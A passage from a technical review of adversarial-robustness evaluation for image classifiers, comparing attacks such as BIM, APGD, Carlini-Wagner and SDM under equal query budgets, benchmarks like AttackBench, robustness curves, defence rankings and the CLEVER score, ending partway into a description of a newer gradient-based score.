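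Some researchers shorten AutoAttack to save computation. Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, left out FAB, cut the steps from 100 to 40 and used a quarter of the CIFAR test images. Wang reports that accuracies were about 0.5 percentage points higher than on RobustBench and argues that comparisons remain fair because every model was tested the same way.

The published figures for existing models only partly support that estimate. On CIFAR-10, three of Wang's four baselines were 0.4 to 0.6 points above their RobustBench results, and the fourth was almost the same. On ImageNet, where Wang used 5,000 images, three of four baselines were about 1.4 points below their RobustBench results. A weaker attack can't give lower accuracy on the same images, so the choice of images probably accounts for much of the difference. Leaving out FAB probably mattered little for these baselines.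 In Croce and Hein's results for ordinary PGD training, for example, APGD with DLR alone came within 0.24 points of the full AutoAttack.

The argument about fairness is weaker for Wang's new defence, which replaces a network's final layer with one that compares distances. Wang acknowledges that the defence masks gradients, so a shortened attack may miss more adversarial examples on the new model than on the baselines. Wang therefore computed adversarial examples on the original classifier and on a smoother version of the new model, and also ran the Square attack on the new model. In these tests, the defence gained 1.6 to 5.6 points on CIFAR-10.

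Wang defines the final result as the lowest accuracy under any attack in the set. Taken literally, this is the 60% in the ten-image example, not the 30%, so scoring by the per-example worst case could reduce the reported gains. The new layer also classifies each image partly by comparing it with averages over the other images in the same batch. The same attack may therefore fail on an image in one batch and succeed in another, so an evaluator would have to fix the batches or average over them before combining the attacks.

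## Attacks compared at equal computing cost, 2020 to 2026

An attack that takes 1,000 steps will usually find more adversarial examples than one that takes 20, even if its method is no better. Researchers who introduce an attack also choose the models, settings and code for the older attacks in their comparison, so, as Cinà and colleagues point out, each new attack appears to beat its predecessors. A fair comparison runs every attack on the same models and images, with the same amount of computation.

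### Fifteen attacks in one set-up

Yinpeng Dong, who had led the work on MI-FGSM, also led an early attempt at a common test. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification*, ran 15 attacks against eight CIFAR-10 models and eight ImageNet models. Where a defence masked its gradients, they gave the white-box attacks a substitute gradient or an average over the defence's random choices. These are the accuracies of seven CIFAR-10 models at 8/255 in L∞:

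| Model | FGSM | BIM | MI-FGSM | DeepFool | NATTACK (no gradients) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-56 | 21.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PGD training | 56.0% | 48.3% | 50.9% | 56.5% | 48.6% |
| TRADES | 60.9% | 56.8% | 58.1% | 60.6% | 55.8% |
| Certified training | 36.6% | 34.3% | 34.9% | 32.9% | 33.1% |
| JPEG compression | 31.2% | 3.2% | 6.1% | 3.1% | 0.0% |
| Random noise inside the network | 29.0% | 23.5% | 25.1% | 35.9% | 48.6% |
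| Ensemble Diversity | 56.0% | 12.2% | 16.7% | 28.7% | 2.4% |

Dong and colleagues, who introduced MI-FGSM, compare it with BIM in their appendix. They give both attacks 20 steps of the same size and set MI-FGSM's decay factor to 1. Momentum brought no benefit with white-box access, as BIM did at least as well on every model. BIM's largest lead was 4.5 percentage points, on Ensemble Diversity.

The attacks in the other columns did not use equal amounts of computation. BIM used 40 queries at each perturbation budget tested, while NATTACK, which uses the model's outputs to estimate where adversarial examples are likely to be, could use up to 20,000. NATTACK reduced accuracy more than BIM did on four of the seven models. A white-box attacker can also run NATTACK, so BIM's results on those four models overstate robustness. The clearest case is Ensemble Diversity, whose accuracy falls to 0% under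 longer attacks even with a third of the perturbation budget.

Dong and colleagues ran the Carlini-Wagner attack only in L2, so their benchmark provides no comparison between it and BIM in L∞. They also limited the attack to 100 steps of Adam, whereas Carlini and Wagner had used 10,000 for each value of c.

MI-FGSM transferred better than BIM on ImageNet, as it had in 2017, but not on CIFAR-10, where the PGD-trained network kept 70.2% accuracy on transferred BIM examples and 70.4% on MI-FGSM examples. Dong and colleagues suggest that BIM overfits to the surrogate more easily when images have more pixels. However, they used adversarially trained surrogates for CIFAR-10 and an ordinary ResNet-152 for ImageNet, and this difference could also explain the result.

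They also found that the ranking of two defences can depend on the perturbation budget. Under white-box attack, TRADES was more accurate than PGD training at a budget of 0.05 and less accurate at 0.15. A follow-up benchmark, *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023), uses MI-FGSM only as a black-box attack. Its white-box attacks are FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack.

### Taking attacks apart

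Named attacks differ in several ways at once, so a comparison between them rarely reveals which difference matters. Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2023), in *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, split the known attacks into parts and recombined the parts in every possible way. Each attack in their study makes six choices:

- the loss: cross-entropy, the Carlini-Wagner loss, DLR, or simply the correct class's logit (4 options)
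- a rule from JSMA or DeepFool for combining the gradients of several classes, or no such rule (3)
- the norm: L0, L2 or L∞ (3)
- a random start or none (2)
- Carlini and Wagner's change of variables or none (2)
- the optimiser: plain gradient steps, Adam, APGD's rule with momentum, or FAB's rule, which steps back towards the original image after a success (4)

The options combine into 576 attacks, eight of which were already known. All 576 ran in the same framework, so differences between software libraries could not affect the results.

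Sheatsley and colleagues included computing time in the attacker's budget:

budget used = size of the perturbation + θ · time taken

When θ = 0, running time is not counted, as in most evaluations. A larger θ penalises slow attacks, such as those that need a separate gradient for every class. Running time is harder to compare across studies than the number of queries because it depends on the hardware and the code.

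They then plotted accuracy against budget for each attack and used the lowest accuracy at each budget as the standard of comparison. No single attack gave the lowest accuracy at every budget. This standard is looser than the per-example worst case. In the earlier example with ten images and three attacks, it would give 60%, the accuracy under the best single attack, instead of 30%.

On MNIST, most of the well-known L∞ attacks were close to the best. The best combination needed a perturbation of 0.22 to bring accuracy below 1%. APGD with DLR needed 0.24, BIM 0.28, and PGD and APGD with cross-entropy 0.29 each. In L2, the Carlini-Wagner attack ranked 69th of 192 and needed twice the perturbation of the best combination.

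The 1% threshold can mislead. DeepFool and FAB cut accuracy steeply with almost no perturbation, but both counted as failures because they did not work on a few images and so never brought accuracy below 1%. Sheatsley and colleagues therefore preferred to rank attacks by the area between each attack's curve and the lowest curve, which takes every budget into account.

Those rankings varied widely between settings. The ranking on CIFAR-10 had no useful relation to those on the other six datasets, which included images, network traffic and malware. Adversarial training also changed the order. On MNIST in L2, with time ignored, the ten best attacks on an ordinary network had a median rank of 445th out of 576 on an adversarially trained one. An evaluator who chooses the attack that works best on undefended networks may therefore choose one of the weakest against the defence being tested.

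### How AttackBench measures an attack

The largest comparison with equal computing resources is AttackBench, which Cinà and colleagues presented at the AAAI conference in 2025. It covers 102 implementations of 20 attacks, taken from six software libraries and the original authors' code. Each implementation may use at most 2,000 queries per image, enough for 1,000 ordinary gradient steps.

Cinà and colleagues enforced the limit without editing anyone's code by wrapping the model in code that counts forward and backward passes. Once an attack has used up its queries for an image, the wrapper returns a correct prediction and a zero gradient, so the attack can make no further progress. The wrapper also keeps the closest adversarial example seen so far, so attacks that return only the last point on their path, a known bug in several libraries, are still credited with earlier successes.

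The benchmark measures distances, so fixed-budget attacks such as BIM need a search for the smallest ε that works. In L∞, the search starts at ε = 1/255 and doubles ε after each failure. If an image's true distance is 6/255, for example, the attack fails at 1/255, 2/255 and 4/255 and succeeds at 8/255, and the search then narrows the range between the last two values. The search runs the attack ten times in total, which leaves about 100 steps per run.

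The score compares an attack's robustness curve with the best curve that all the attacks together can produce. For each image, Cinà and colleagues take the smallest distance that any of the attacks found, and these distances define the best curve. Let ε_0 be the budget at which that curve reaches zero, and let A be the area under an attack's own curve from 0 to ε_0. The attack's score on one model is

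score = (ρ(0) · ε_0 − A) / (ρ(0) · ε_0 − A_best)

where ρ(0) is accuracy without any attack. An attack that always matches the best known distance scores 1, and one that never succeeds within ε_0 scores 0. The overall score is the average over models, which the benchmark reports as a percentage.

In an example with five images, the smallest known distances are 0, 1, 3, 6 and 11 levels. Accuracy without an attack is 80% and ε_0 is 11 levels, so ρ(0) · ε_0 is 8.8. The area under the best curve is the average distance, 4.2. Another attack finds distances of 0, 1, 4 and 7 levels and fails on the last image, which gives it an area of 4.6. Its score is (8.8 − 4.6)/(8.8 − 4.2), or 91%.

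Failing on the hardest image did not lower this attack's score, because ε_0 is that image's own distance. That distance also sets the scale for errors on the other images. If the hardest image had needed 101 levels instead of 11, the attack would have scored 99% with the same errors on the others. In AttackBench, the plotted L∞ curves for one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network extend to 0.25, eight times the usual budget of 8/255. Two attacks that score 97% and 99% on such a network could still differ noticeably in the robust accuracy they give at 8/255.

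The best curve in AttackBench also covers only gradient-based attacks. One of the five CIFAR-10 models uses the k-Winners-Take-All defence, against which the gradient-free Square attack had been far more effective than APGD. The smallest distances AttackBench found for that model are therefore probably too large, which would make the attacks' scores on it too high.

### BIM near the top, Carlini-Wagner near the bottom

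These are the overall L∞ scores for selected attacks. The published tables list only the top five attacks for each dataset and the weakest for CIFAR-10, so some entries are missing.

| Attack (library) | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| APGD, targeted (original on CIFAR-10, AdvLib on ImageNet) | 97.6 | 99.2 |
| APGD (original on CIFAR-10, AdvLib on ImageNet) | 97.5 | 97.0 |
| BIM (Foolbox) | 94.6 | 98.0 |
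| PGD (AdvLib) | 93.2 | – |
| PDPGD, a minimum-norm attack (AdvLib) | 90.8 | 98.2 |
| FGSM (several libraries) | 62.9 | – |
| Carlini-Wagner (ART) | 62.5 | – |
| DeepFool (Foolbox) | 46.8 | – |

BIM dates from 2016, yet it scored within three points of the best attack on CIFAR-10 and within about one point on ImageNet. Most of its deficit on CIFAR-10 came from the k-Winners-Take-All model, where it scored 83.5 and targeted APGD scored 94.7. On the undefended network, BIM scored 98.4 and targeted APGD 99.5. The fixed-budget attacks also did well against minimum-norm attacks at finding small perturbations, the task minimum-norm attacks are designed for, so searching over ε is an efficient way to find them.

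The Carlini-Wagner result looks very poor, because FGSM got almost the same score with 60 queries per image, while Carlini-Wagner used about 1,960. Carlini-Wagner was also slower than BIM, with a listed running time of 2,314 seconds against 692. Those two times may come from different models, but Cinà and colleagues also give times for individual models, and on three of these Carlini-Wagner took between 7 and 14 times as long as BIM.

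Running times are a poor way to compare algorithms. On the undefended network, AdvLib's PGD took 261 seconds and Foolbox's BIM took 692, although the two methods are almost identical and made the same number of passes.

The query limit also affects the Carlini-Wagner attack more than the others. Most implementations use 10,000 steps by default and repeat the run for several values of c. Cinà and colleagues reduced the steps so that the whole search fit into 2,000 queries, a two-hundredth of what Carlini and Wagner allowed in their own tests. The benchmark therefore shows that the Carlini-Wagner attack is a bad choice when computation is scarce, but not how small a perturbation it can find with its usual settings.

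The L∞ version was also never the main one. In L2, the norm that most people use it for, the attack does much better, though the result depends on whose code runs it:

| L2 attack and library | Undefended | Certified training | k-Winners-Take-All | Adversarial training | Average of five models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDN, Foolbox | 98.0 | 88.7 | 83.2 | 96.6 | 92.9 |
| BIM, Foolbox | 97.4 | 71.5 | 82.2 | 95.3 | 88.3 |
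| Carlini-Wagner, AdvLib | 96.0 | 58.2 | 79.0 | 94.4 | 81.8 |
| Carlini-Wagner, Foolbox | 95.8 | 58.3 | 67.3 | 94.4 | 78.6 |
| Carlini-Wagner, CleverHans | 95.5 | 44.0 | 61.2 | 95.5 | 78.3 |
| Carlini-Wagner, ART | 84.8 | 46.6 | 58.0 | 68.8 | 69.4 |
| Carlini-Wagner, TorchAttacks | 65.3 | 60.3 | 69.3 | 84.4 | 64.8 |
| BIM, ART | 34.2 | 13.6 | 40.4 | 23.8 | 22.6 |

When well implemented, the Carlini-Wagner attack came within about two points of DDN on the undefended and adversarially trained networks, even with so few queries, but it fell 30 points behind on the network with certified training. DDN adjusts the allowed distance at every step, so it doesn't need to use queries to search for c.

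AttackBench's pool of 20 attacks does not include MI-FGSM, so its results cannot show how strong MI-FGSM is. The best evidence with equal computation remains the 20-step comparison by Dong and colleagues, in which BIM was at least as strong as MI-FGSM. APGD uses momentum, but it also shortens its steps, so its high scores cannot be attributed to momentum alone.

### The same attack in different code

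BIM's score depended heavily on the implementation, as the last row of the L2 table shows. It averaged 88.3 with Foolbox's code and 22.6 with ART's, a far larger gap than any between the leading attacks. ART's version found adversarial examples for 95.7% of images, but they were much farther from the originals than necessary, so a success rate with no limit on distance would have hidden the problem.

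Default settings explain some of these differences. ART's version of APGD scored 77.5 in L∞ on CIFAR-10, compared with 97.5 for the original code. ART's version defaults to five random starts instead of one, so it uses more queries at each ε and reaches the query limit before trying the smaller values. Restarts often help when computation is unlimited, but under a fixed limit they leave fewer queries for the rest of the search.

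Other differences are harder to explain. On ImageNet, Cinà and colleagues report that the original APGD scored 36.2 in L2 and 39.1 in L∞, while AdvLib's version scored 95.9 and 97.0. They note that the original used cross-entropy loss, while AdvLib uses DLR by default. The loss is unlikely to explain a gap of almost 60 points, because the original code did very well on CIFAR-10 with the same loss. Their summary table also groups the original with AdvLib's version at 95.9 in L2, which contradicts the score of 36.2.

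Some of the code crashed. The original Brendel-Bethge code stops if it can't find a misclassified starting point for every image, and Foolbox's L0 version of FMN, another minimum-norm attack, fails with an indexing error. Crashes are less dangerous than silent failures, which can be mistaken for robustness.

At least one attack that silently failed was also scored as if it had worked. TorchAttacks' version of APGD made one forward pass and no backward passes on the undefended network in L2. Its success rate of 5.2% equals the network's error rate on unaltered images, so it found no adversarial examples. The formula should give it 0, but its listed score is 66.2. Scores for other implementations with low success rates may be too high for the same reason, including the 62.5 for the Carlini-Wagner attack in L∞, which succeeded on only 86.2% of images. The leading attacks succeeded on almost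 every image, so this should not affect their ranking.

### When a higher loss does not fool the model

PGD and BIM usually try to maximise cross-entropy, although a correct prediction can have a higher loss than a wrong one. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SDM*, studied how often this makes an attack fail. They call the results "high-loss non-adversarial examples", and illustrate them with two altered versions of one CIFAR-10 image, both within 8/255:

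| Probability of the correct class | Highest probability of a wrong class | Cross-entropy loss | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30.25% | 20.24% | 1.196 | Fails |
| 34.74% | 57.45% | 1.057 | Succeeds |

Cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the correct class. The failed attack lowered that probability more than the successful one did, but it spread the rest over nine wrong classes, none of which became more probable than the correct one. The successful attack concentrated most of the remaining probability on one wrong class.

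Liu and colleagues compared PGD with the Carlini-Wagner attack on an adversarially trained ResNet-18 and found 190 images on which only the Carlini-Wagner attack succeeded. On those images, PGD reached a loss that was on average 0.105 higher than the Carlini-Wagner attack's, so it failed because the loss was the wrong quantity to maximise. Across their tests, they put the share of such images at 1.5% to 3%.

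Their own attack, Sequential Difference Maximization (SDM), takes the same sign-of-gradient steps as BIM but changes the loss as it goes:

1. Lower the probability of the correct class for a set number of steps.
2. Continue from there with a loss that compares the highest wrong class with the correct one.
3. Repeat with further versions of that loss, which also push down the third, fourth and fifth most likely classes in turn.
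4. Go back to step 1 for another cycle, starting from the latest image.

While the attack is still failing, the loss in steps 2 and 3 is essentially

(P_w − P_y) / (P_w − P_n)

where P_y is the probability of the correct class, P_w the highest probability of a wrong class, and P_n the n-th highest overall. For the failed attack in the table, the third most likely class has a probability of 9.83%, so with n = 3 the loss is −0.10/0.10, or about −0.96. The attack can raise it by narrowing the gap to the correct class or by taking probability away from the third class. A 500-step run consists of four cycles of five stages, with 25 steps in each stage.

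Liu and colleagues tested SDM on a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10, with budgets of 8/255 in L∞ and 1.0 in L2. Each attack had 500 steps, which APGD divided into ten runs of 50. MART is a variant of adversarial training. The table gives success rates, so higher numbers mean stronger attacks:

| Attack | PGD training, L∞ | MART, L∞ | PGD training, L2 | MART, L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 56.55% | 48.47% | 71.12% | 60.42% |
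| APGD | 57.28% | 49.37% | 71.95% | 62.05% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 56.28% | 53.70% | 70.26% | 48.60% |
| SDM | 58.79% | 54.43% | 72.64% | 68.02% |

Liu and colleagues modified the Carlini-Wagner attack to keep its perturbations within the budget in the same way as PGD's. On the PGD-trained network in L∞, it was about as strong as PGD. Both attacks succeeded on 54.71% of the images, PGD alone on another 1.84%, and the Carlini-Wagner attack alone on 1.57%. An evaluator who ran both and counted an image as broken if either attack succeeded would reach 58.12%. That is more than APGD achieved and only 0.67 points less than SDM, but it takes 1,000 steps instead of 500.

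The choice of attack mattered more for MART. Its measured robustness advantage over ordinary PGD training is 8 points under PGD in L∞, about 4 under SDM and less than 3 under the Carlini-Wagner attack. Much of MART's apparent advantage therefore comes from PGD being less effective against it.

In L2 the Carlini-Wagner attack drops to last place, almost 12 points behind PGD on the MART network. This is surprising because Carlini and Wagner designed it mainly for L2, and the results at larger budgets suggest that it was run incorrectly. On the PGD-trained network, its success rate rose only from 94.73% to 94.74% as the L2 budget grew from 2.5 to 3.0, while PGD reached 99.99%. The L2 column is therefore weak evidence against the method itself.

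SDM's lead over APGD also calls for some caution. The runs had 50 steps, half as many as in AutoAttack, and APGD's results follow PGD's so closely that it probably used cross-entropy, the weakest of the three losses that Croce and Hein had tried with it. In L∞ on the MART network, SDM beat APGD by 5 points but the Carlini-Wagner attack by only 0.7, so most of the gain over APGD may come from dropping cross-entropy. On CIFAR-10, APGD was slightly stronger than SDM at perturbation budgets of 16/255 and above (92.93% against 92.63% at 16/255), although Liu and colleagues write that SDM did best at every budget.

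All four training methods in these tests were forms of adversarial training. SDM's losses use probabilities instead of logits, so its gradient would vanish on a network with very large logits, as the gradient of cross-entropy did on defensively distilled networks. SDM may therefore be efficient for testing adversarially trained networks but unreliable for testing defences that mask their gradients.

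### Which parts of an attack matter

Nearly all of the leading attacks in AttackBench normalise the gradient, either by taking its sign or by rescaling it to a fixed length, so the size of the gradient doesn't affect the length of a step. The original Carlini-Wagner attack doesn't normalise the gradient. AttackBench did not test normalisation by itself, so it is hard to separate the effect of normalisation from the effects of other features the leading attacks share.

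No attack that took first place in AttackBench used a fixed step size. But BIM's results show that shrinking the step size often helps only a little, as Croce and Hein's comparison of PGD and APGD with the same loss had also suggested. It helped more on k-Winners-Take-All, whose gradients are accurate only over very short distances.

Changing the loss made a difference of about 5 points on the MART network and almost none on the PGD-trained one. Croce and Hein also got better results with the margin and DLR losses than with cross-entropy. On Sheatsley and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, however, cross-entropy beat DLR in 96% of matched comparisons. They suggest that attacks work best with the loss used in training. Their comparisons also cover many unusual combinations of attack parts and the whole range of budgets, while Croce and Hein tested good attacks at the standard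 budgets. Croce and Hein's evidence is more relevant for measuring robust accuracy at 8/255, but the disagreement is a good reason to run more than one loss.

Carlini and Wagner's change of variables seems to do more harm than good. In all 86 statistically significant comparisons of it that Sheatsley and colleagues found, attacks did better without it. Random starts helped in 51 of 83 significant comparisons, so they are useful but not reliable. Adam was the better optimiser in half of the significant comparisons, plain gradient steps in a third, and APGD's rule with momentum in only 16%. In AttackBench, few of the leading attacks used Adam or momentum.

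Errors and default settings in an attack's code can affect results more than all of these choices. A results table that lists "BIM" or "CW" should name the library and version, the loss, the number of restarts and the total number of queries. Before testing a new defence, an evaluator can also run the code on a public model whose robust accuracy is well known. If ART's version of BIM produces much larger L2 distances on that model than Foolbox's does, the problem is in the attack code, not the model.

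## From one perturbation size to a whole curve, and what a full evaluation costs

Robust accuracy at a single budget, such as 8/255 in L∞, can mislead because the order of two defences may depend on the budget. Suppose these are the smallest adversarial changes, in pixel levels, for two defences on the same five images:

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Image 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
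| Defence A | 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 5.2 |
| Defence B | 0 | 2 | 7 | 12 | 14 | 7.0 |

At a budget of 3 levels, defence A has 100% robust accuracy and defence B has 60%. At 8 levels, A has 0% and B has 40%. Their robustness curves cross, so neither defence is better at every budget.

Scionis and colleagues found such crossings among 30 defences, 20 for CIFAR-10 and ten for ImageNet, which they ranked with AutoAttack at ten budgets in each norm. As the budget varied, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 defences moved at least five places in the ranking under L2, and all ten ImageNet defences moved at least two under L∞. In one L2 example, a network trained against L∞ changes kept 71.1% accuracy at the standard budget of 0.5, compared with 58.9% for a network trained against L1, L2 and L∞ changes, but the second network was more robust at larger budgets.

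Some of these changes in ranking don't matter in practice. At very small budgets the ranking mostly reflects accuracy on unaltered images, and the L2 ranking includes networks trained for different norms. In L∞, the researchers found only one pair of defences that swapped ranks above the standard budget, so most of the L∞ reordering probably happens below it.

### Building an ensemble within a query limit

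A minimum-norm attack gives a whole curve in one run, but no single attack finds the smallest change for every image. Scionis and colleagues therefore ran seven minimum-norm attacks and kept the smallest distance that any of them found for each image. The attacks cover L0, L1 (the sum of the absolute changes), L2 and L∞, and include DDN and FMN but not the Carlini-Wagner attack. They also ran versions aimed at each of the nine most likely wrong classes and, where the attack allows it, five random restarts. Each run could use up to 1,000 queries per image.

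One of the seven attacks, APGD_min, is new. It turns APGD, a fixed-budget attack, into a minimum-norm attack. It uses the gradient to estimate the distance to the decision boundary and takes that distance as its first budget. It then shrinks the budget after each success and enlarges it after each failure, so one run replaces a search over many values of ε.

Running the whole pool would take too many queries, so the researchers used a greedy procedure to choose part of it:

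1. Start with no queries for any attack.
2. For each attack, consider raising its allowance to any higher multiple of 100 queries, up to 1,000.
3. Calculate how much each change would raise the ensemble's AttackBench score, which measures how close its curve comes to the best curve from the whole pool. Divide that gain by the number of extra queries.
4. Make the change with the largest gain per query.
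5. Repeat until the query limit is reached or no change helps.

If 400 queries for one attack would raise the score by 2 points and 100 queries for another would raise it by 1 point, the 100-query change comes first because it raises the score more per query. The procedure does not always find the best combination, but checking every combination would be impractical.

Scionis and colleagues built ensembles with limits of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image. Each larger ensemble extends the smaller one, so an evaluator can start with 4,000 queries and continue later. The researchers chose the ensembles using 17 of the defences and tested them on the other 13, with 1,000 images each. In L∞, the smallest ensemble uses 3,200 queries on versions of APGD_min and 800 on FMN. DDN did well in AttackBench's L2 tests, but no L2 ensemble includes it, presumably because the other attacks already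 found nearly everything it could.

### Results against AutoAttack

These are the results of the 12,000-query ensembles on the 13 held-out defences:

| | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches or beats AutoAttack over the whole curve | 13 of 13 | 12 of 13 | 10 of 13 |
| Matches or beats AutoAttack at the standard budget | 10 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 5 of 13 |
| Average robust accuracy at the standard budget, compared with AutoAttack | 0.6 points lower | 1.5 points lower | 0.2 points higher |

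The first row somewhat favours the ensembles. AutoAttack measures one point on the curve at a time, so the researchers ran it at ten budgets and joined the results with straight lines. AutoAttack looks weaker than it is wherever the true curve falls below a line. The second row favours AutoAttack, because the greedy procedure optimised the ensembles for the whole curve rather than the standard budget.

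The L2 result needs a qualification because none of the 13 held-out networks had been trained for L2; 12 had been trained for L∞ and one for L0. The largest improvement was on an ImageNet network trained for L∞, where L2 accuracy was 20.3% under AutoAttack and 15.5% under the ensemble. Four of the other 17 defences had been trained for L2. The ensemble matched AutoAttack on three of these and was 0.1 points worse on the fourth, even though the researchers had used these networks to choose the ensemble.

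The two methods are therefore about equally strong when the test uses the norm the network was trained for. In L∞, AutoAttack's average lead of 0.2 points is only two images in 1,000. AutoAttack seems to miss more adversarial examples when the test uses a different norm, and the ensembles are most useful in that case.

### Why robust images take the longest

The number of queries AutoAttack needs depends on the defence. In these tests, at the standard budgets, it averaged from 183 queries per image for a network with 0% robust accuracy to 7,566 for one with 77.1%. AutoAttack runs its four attacks in sequence, so a fragile image may drop out during the first one. An image that survives all four uses about 9,700 queries: roughly 200 for the first APGD run, 1,800 for targeted APGD, 2,700 for FAB and 5,000 for Square.

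The new ensembles use the same number of queries for every defence, because a minimum-norm attack keeps searching for a smaller perturbation after its first success. At 4,000 queries, they use fewer than AutoAttack on networks with more than about 40% robust accuracy and more on weaker ones. The two larger ensembles use more queries than a single AutoAttack run on all 30 defences. But tracing a curve with AutoAttack requires a run at each of many perturbation budgets, which can take tens of thousands of queries per image. The ensembles therefore save computation when an evaluator wants the whole curve, but AutoAttack is the better choice for measuring accuracy only at 8/255.

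An evaluator can also save queries by rejecting weak defences early. More queries can only find smaller adversarial changes, so they can only lower a defence's curve. If a new defence's curve after 4,000 queries is already below an established defence's curve after 12,000, on the same images and in the same norm, running the remaining 8,000 queries can't change the ranking. In an L∞ example from Scionis and colleagues, the new defence had 36.0% accuracy at 8/255 after 4,000 queries, and the established one had 66.7% after 12,000. If the curves are close or cross, the evaluator has to continue.

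The rule determines which defence does better against this ensemble, but not which is more robust, because the rival's curve is also only an upper bound on robustness and an adaptive attack might lower it below the candidate's.

### Trimming AutoAttack

Another way to save queries is to leave out parts of AutoAttack. Melis, Scionis and colleagues, in *Less Is More?* (2025), measured what each part adds, using 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and four networks. Three were adversarially trained, and the fourth used the k-Winners-Take-All defence, which masks gradients. These are the results for two of them at 8/255 in L∞:

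| Attacks run so far | Adversarially trained WideResNet | Queries per image | k-Winners-Take-All | Queries per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy | 71.4% | 196 | 34.4% | 142 |
| … and targeted APGD | 67.8% | 1,440 | 23.3% | 610 |
| … and FAB | 67.8% | 3,290 | 23.3% | 1,210 |
| … and Square | 67.8% | 6,683 | 13.7% | 1,766 |

On the WideResNet, the first two attacks gave the same robust accuracy as all four, using about a fifth of the queries. The other two adversarially trained networks showed the same pattern, with differences of at most 0.1 points. Random starts and averaging over random transformations also made almost no difference. The averaging result is unsurprising because these networks make no random choices.

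Melis and colleagues recommend the two APGD attacks for ordinary robust models and the full set where an evaluator suspects gradient masking. But Square is AutoAttack's main way of detecting masking, so an evaluator who leaves it out may have no reason to suspect it. Running Square on a sample of the surviving images would be a compromise that takes less compute. On the k-Winners-Take-All network, Square broke 96 of the 233 images that had survived the other attacks, so even a sample of 50 would almost certainly have revealed the problem.

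The ensembles of Scionis and colleagues give no such warning. Their pool contains only white-box gradient attacks, and they acknowledge that it isn't a fair test of defences that mask gradients or contain steps without a useful derivative. On such a defence, every attack in the pool may fail for the same reason, and the ensemble can then match the pool's best curve while both are far above the true one. They suggest adding black-box attacks, which would be straightforward because the method needs only a distance for each image.

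### Ranking defences without choosing a budget

Scionis and colleagues also use the curves to rank defences. They build a "defence frontier" from the largest distance that any defence in the pool achieved on each image. A defence's score, the Defense Optimality Index, is the area under its own curve divided by the area under the frontier.

In the five-image example, the larger distances for each image are 4, 5, 7, 12 and 14, which average 8.4. The area under a curve equals the average distance, so defence A scores 5.2/8.4, or 62%, and defence B scores 7.0/8.4, or 83%. Every defence's area is divided by the same number, so the scores rank defences by average distance. Adding a new defence can change the scores but not the order of the existing defences.

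This ranking avoids choosing a single ε by giving every budget equal weight, including budgets large enough to change what a picture shows. Defence B ranks above A because of two very robust images, although A is better at every budget below 5 levels. Someone who expects only small perturbations should prefer A. The researchers also advise users to consider which part of the curve matters for their purpose.

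The choice of norm matters even more than the choice of budget. These are the ranks of five of the 20 CIFAR-10 defences:

| Norms used in training | L0 rank | L1 rank | L2 rank | L∞ rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 13 | 14 | 16 | 1 |
| L2 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 12 |
| L1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 16 |
| L0 | 1 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| L1, L2 and L∞ | 2 | 3 | 7 | 15 |

The network that ranks first in L∞ ranks in the bottom half in every other norm. Even training on three norms did not produce a high rank in L∞. These networks differ in architecture and training data, so the table does not isolate the effect of the training norm.

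### Scores that use no attack

A measure of robustness that did not depend on attacks would avoid the question of whether the attack was strong enough. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, proposed one called CLEVER. It rests on a simple fact about slopes. A wrong class j can win only after the gap between its logit and the correct class's has fallen to zero. If S is the steepest slope of that gap anywhere near the image, then

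smallest adversarial change ≥ (z_y − z_j) / S

With a gap of 6 and a steepest slope of 20 per unit of L2 distance, no change shorter than 0.3 can make class j win. With the true value of S, this would be a certificate. CLEVER estimates S by sampling:

1. Choose 1,024 random points near the image, compute the gradient of the gap at each, and keep the steepest slope.
2. Repeat this 500 times to get 500 maxima.
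3. Fit a probability distribution for extreme values to those maxima, and take its upper limit as S.

With these settings, one image and one target class require 512,000 gradients, or about a million queries. That is roughly 100 times what AutoAttack uses on an image that survives all four of its attacks.

The estimate can also be badly wrong. For an MNIST network with the bounded ReLU defence, which caps the output of each neuron, the average CLEVER score for the least likely target class was 3.31 in L2. The Carlini-Wagner attack found adversarial examples for the same images at an average distance of 2.35, so 3.31 can't be a valid lower bound. The undefended network scored only 1.26, although the attack's average distance was almost the same, at 2.38. CLEVER therefore made the defended network look 2.6 times as robust as the undefended one, even though the defence was ineffective.

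Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that CLEVER estimates a bound without proving one, and showed how to defeat it. Suppose a network first rounds each pixel value to one of 255 levels. The rounding function is flat almost everywhere, so the gradient at a random point is almost always zero. CLEVER then gives the network a very high score, as if its output were constant, although the rounding hardly changes its predictions.

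CLEVER's theory does not cover functions with jumps, but Goodfellow replaced each jump with a steep ramp so that the function meets the theory's conditions. The ramps can be made so narrow that sampling is almost certain to miss them. Numerical rounding can accidentally have a similar effect, and CLEVER gives no warning of it.

In *On Extensions of CLEVER*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) replied that CLEVER uses logits, which avoids the vanishing softmax gradients of defensive distillation, and that its random sampling can escape misleading gradients close to the image. To compute gradients through rounding, they used BPDA's smooth approximation. On an ImageNet network, with the most likely wrong class as the target, the average score fell from 0.142 without a defence to 0.102 with coarser pixel values and 0.115 with JPEG compression, so neither transformation made the network look more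 robust.

This reply works only if the evaluator knows which step masks the gradient and has a suitable substitute. Goodfellow had already accepted that CLEVER might give reasonable estimates under those conditions. CLEVER is therefore still vulnerable to gradient masking unless the evaluator adapts it in the same way as a gradient attack.

A more recent score is much cheaper to compute. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy*, start from the observation that the input gradients of robust networks tend to follow the shapes in a picture, while those of weaker networks look more scattered. Their score, Structural Gradient Alignment (SGA), works as follows:

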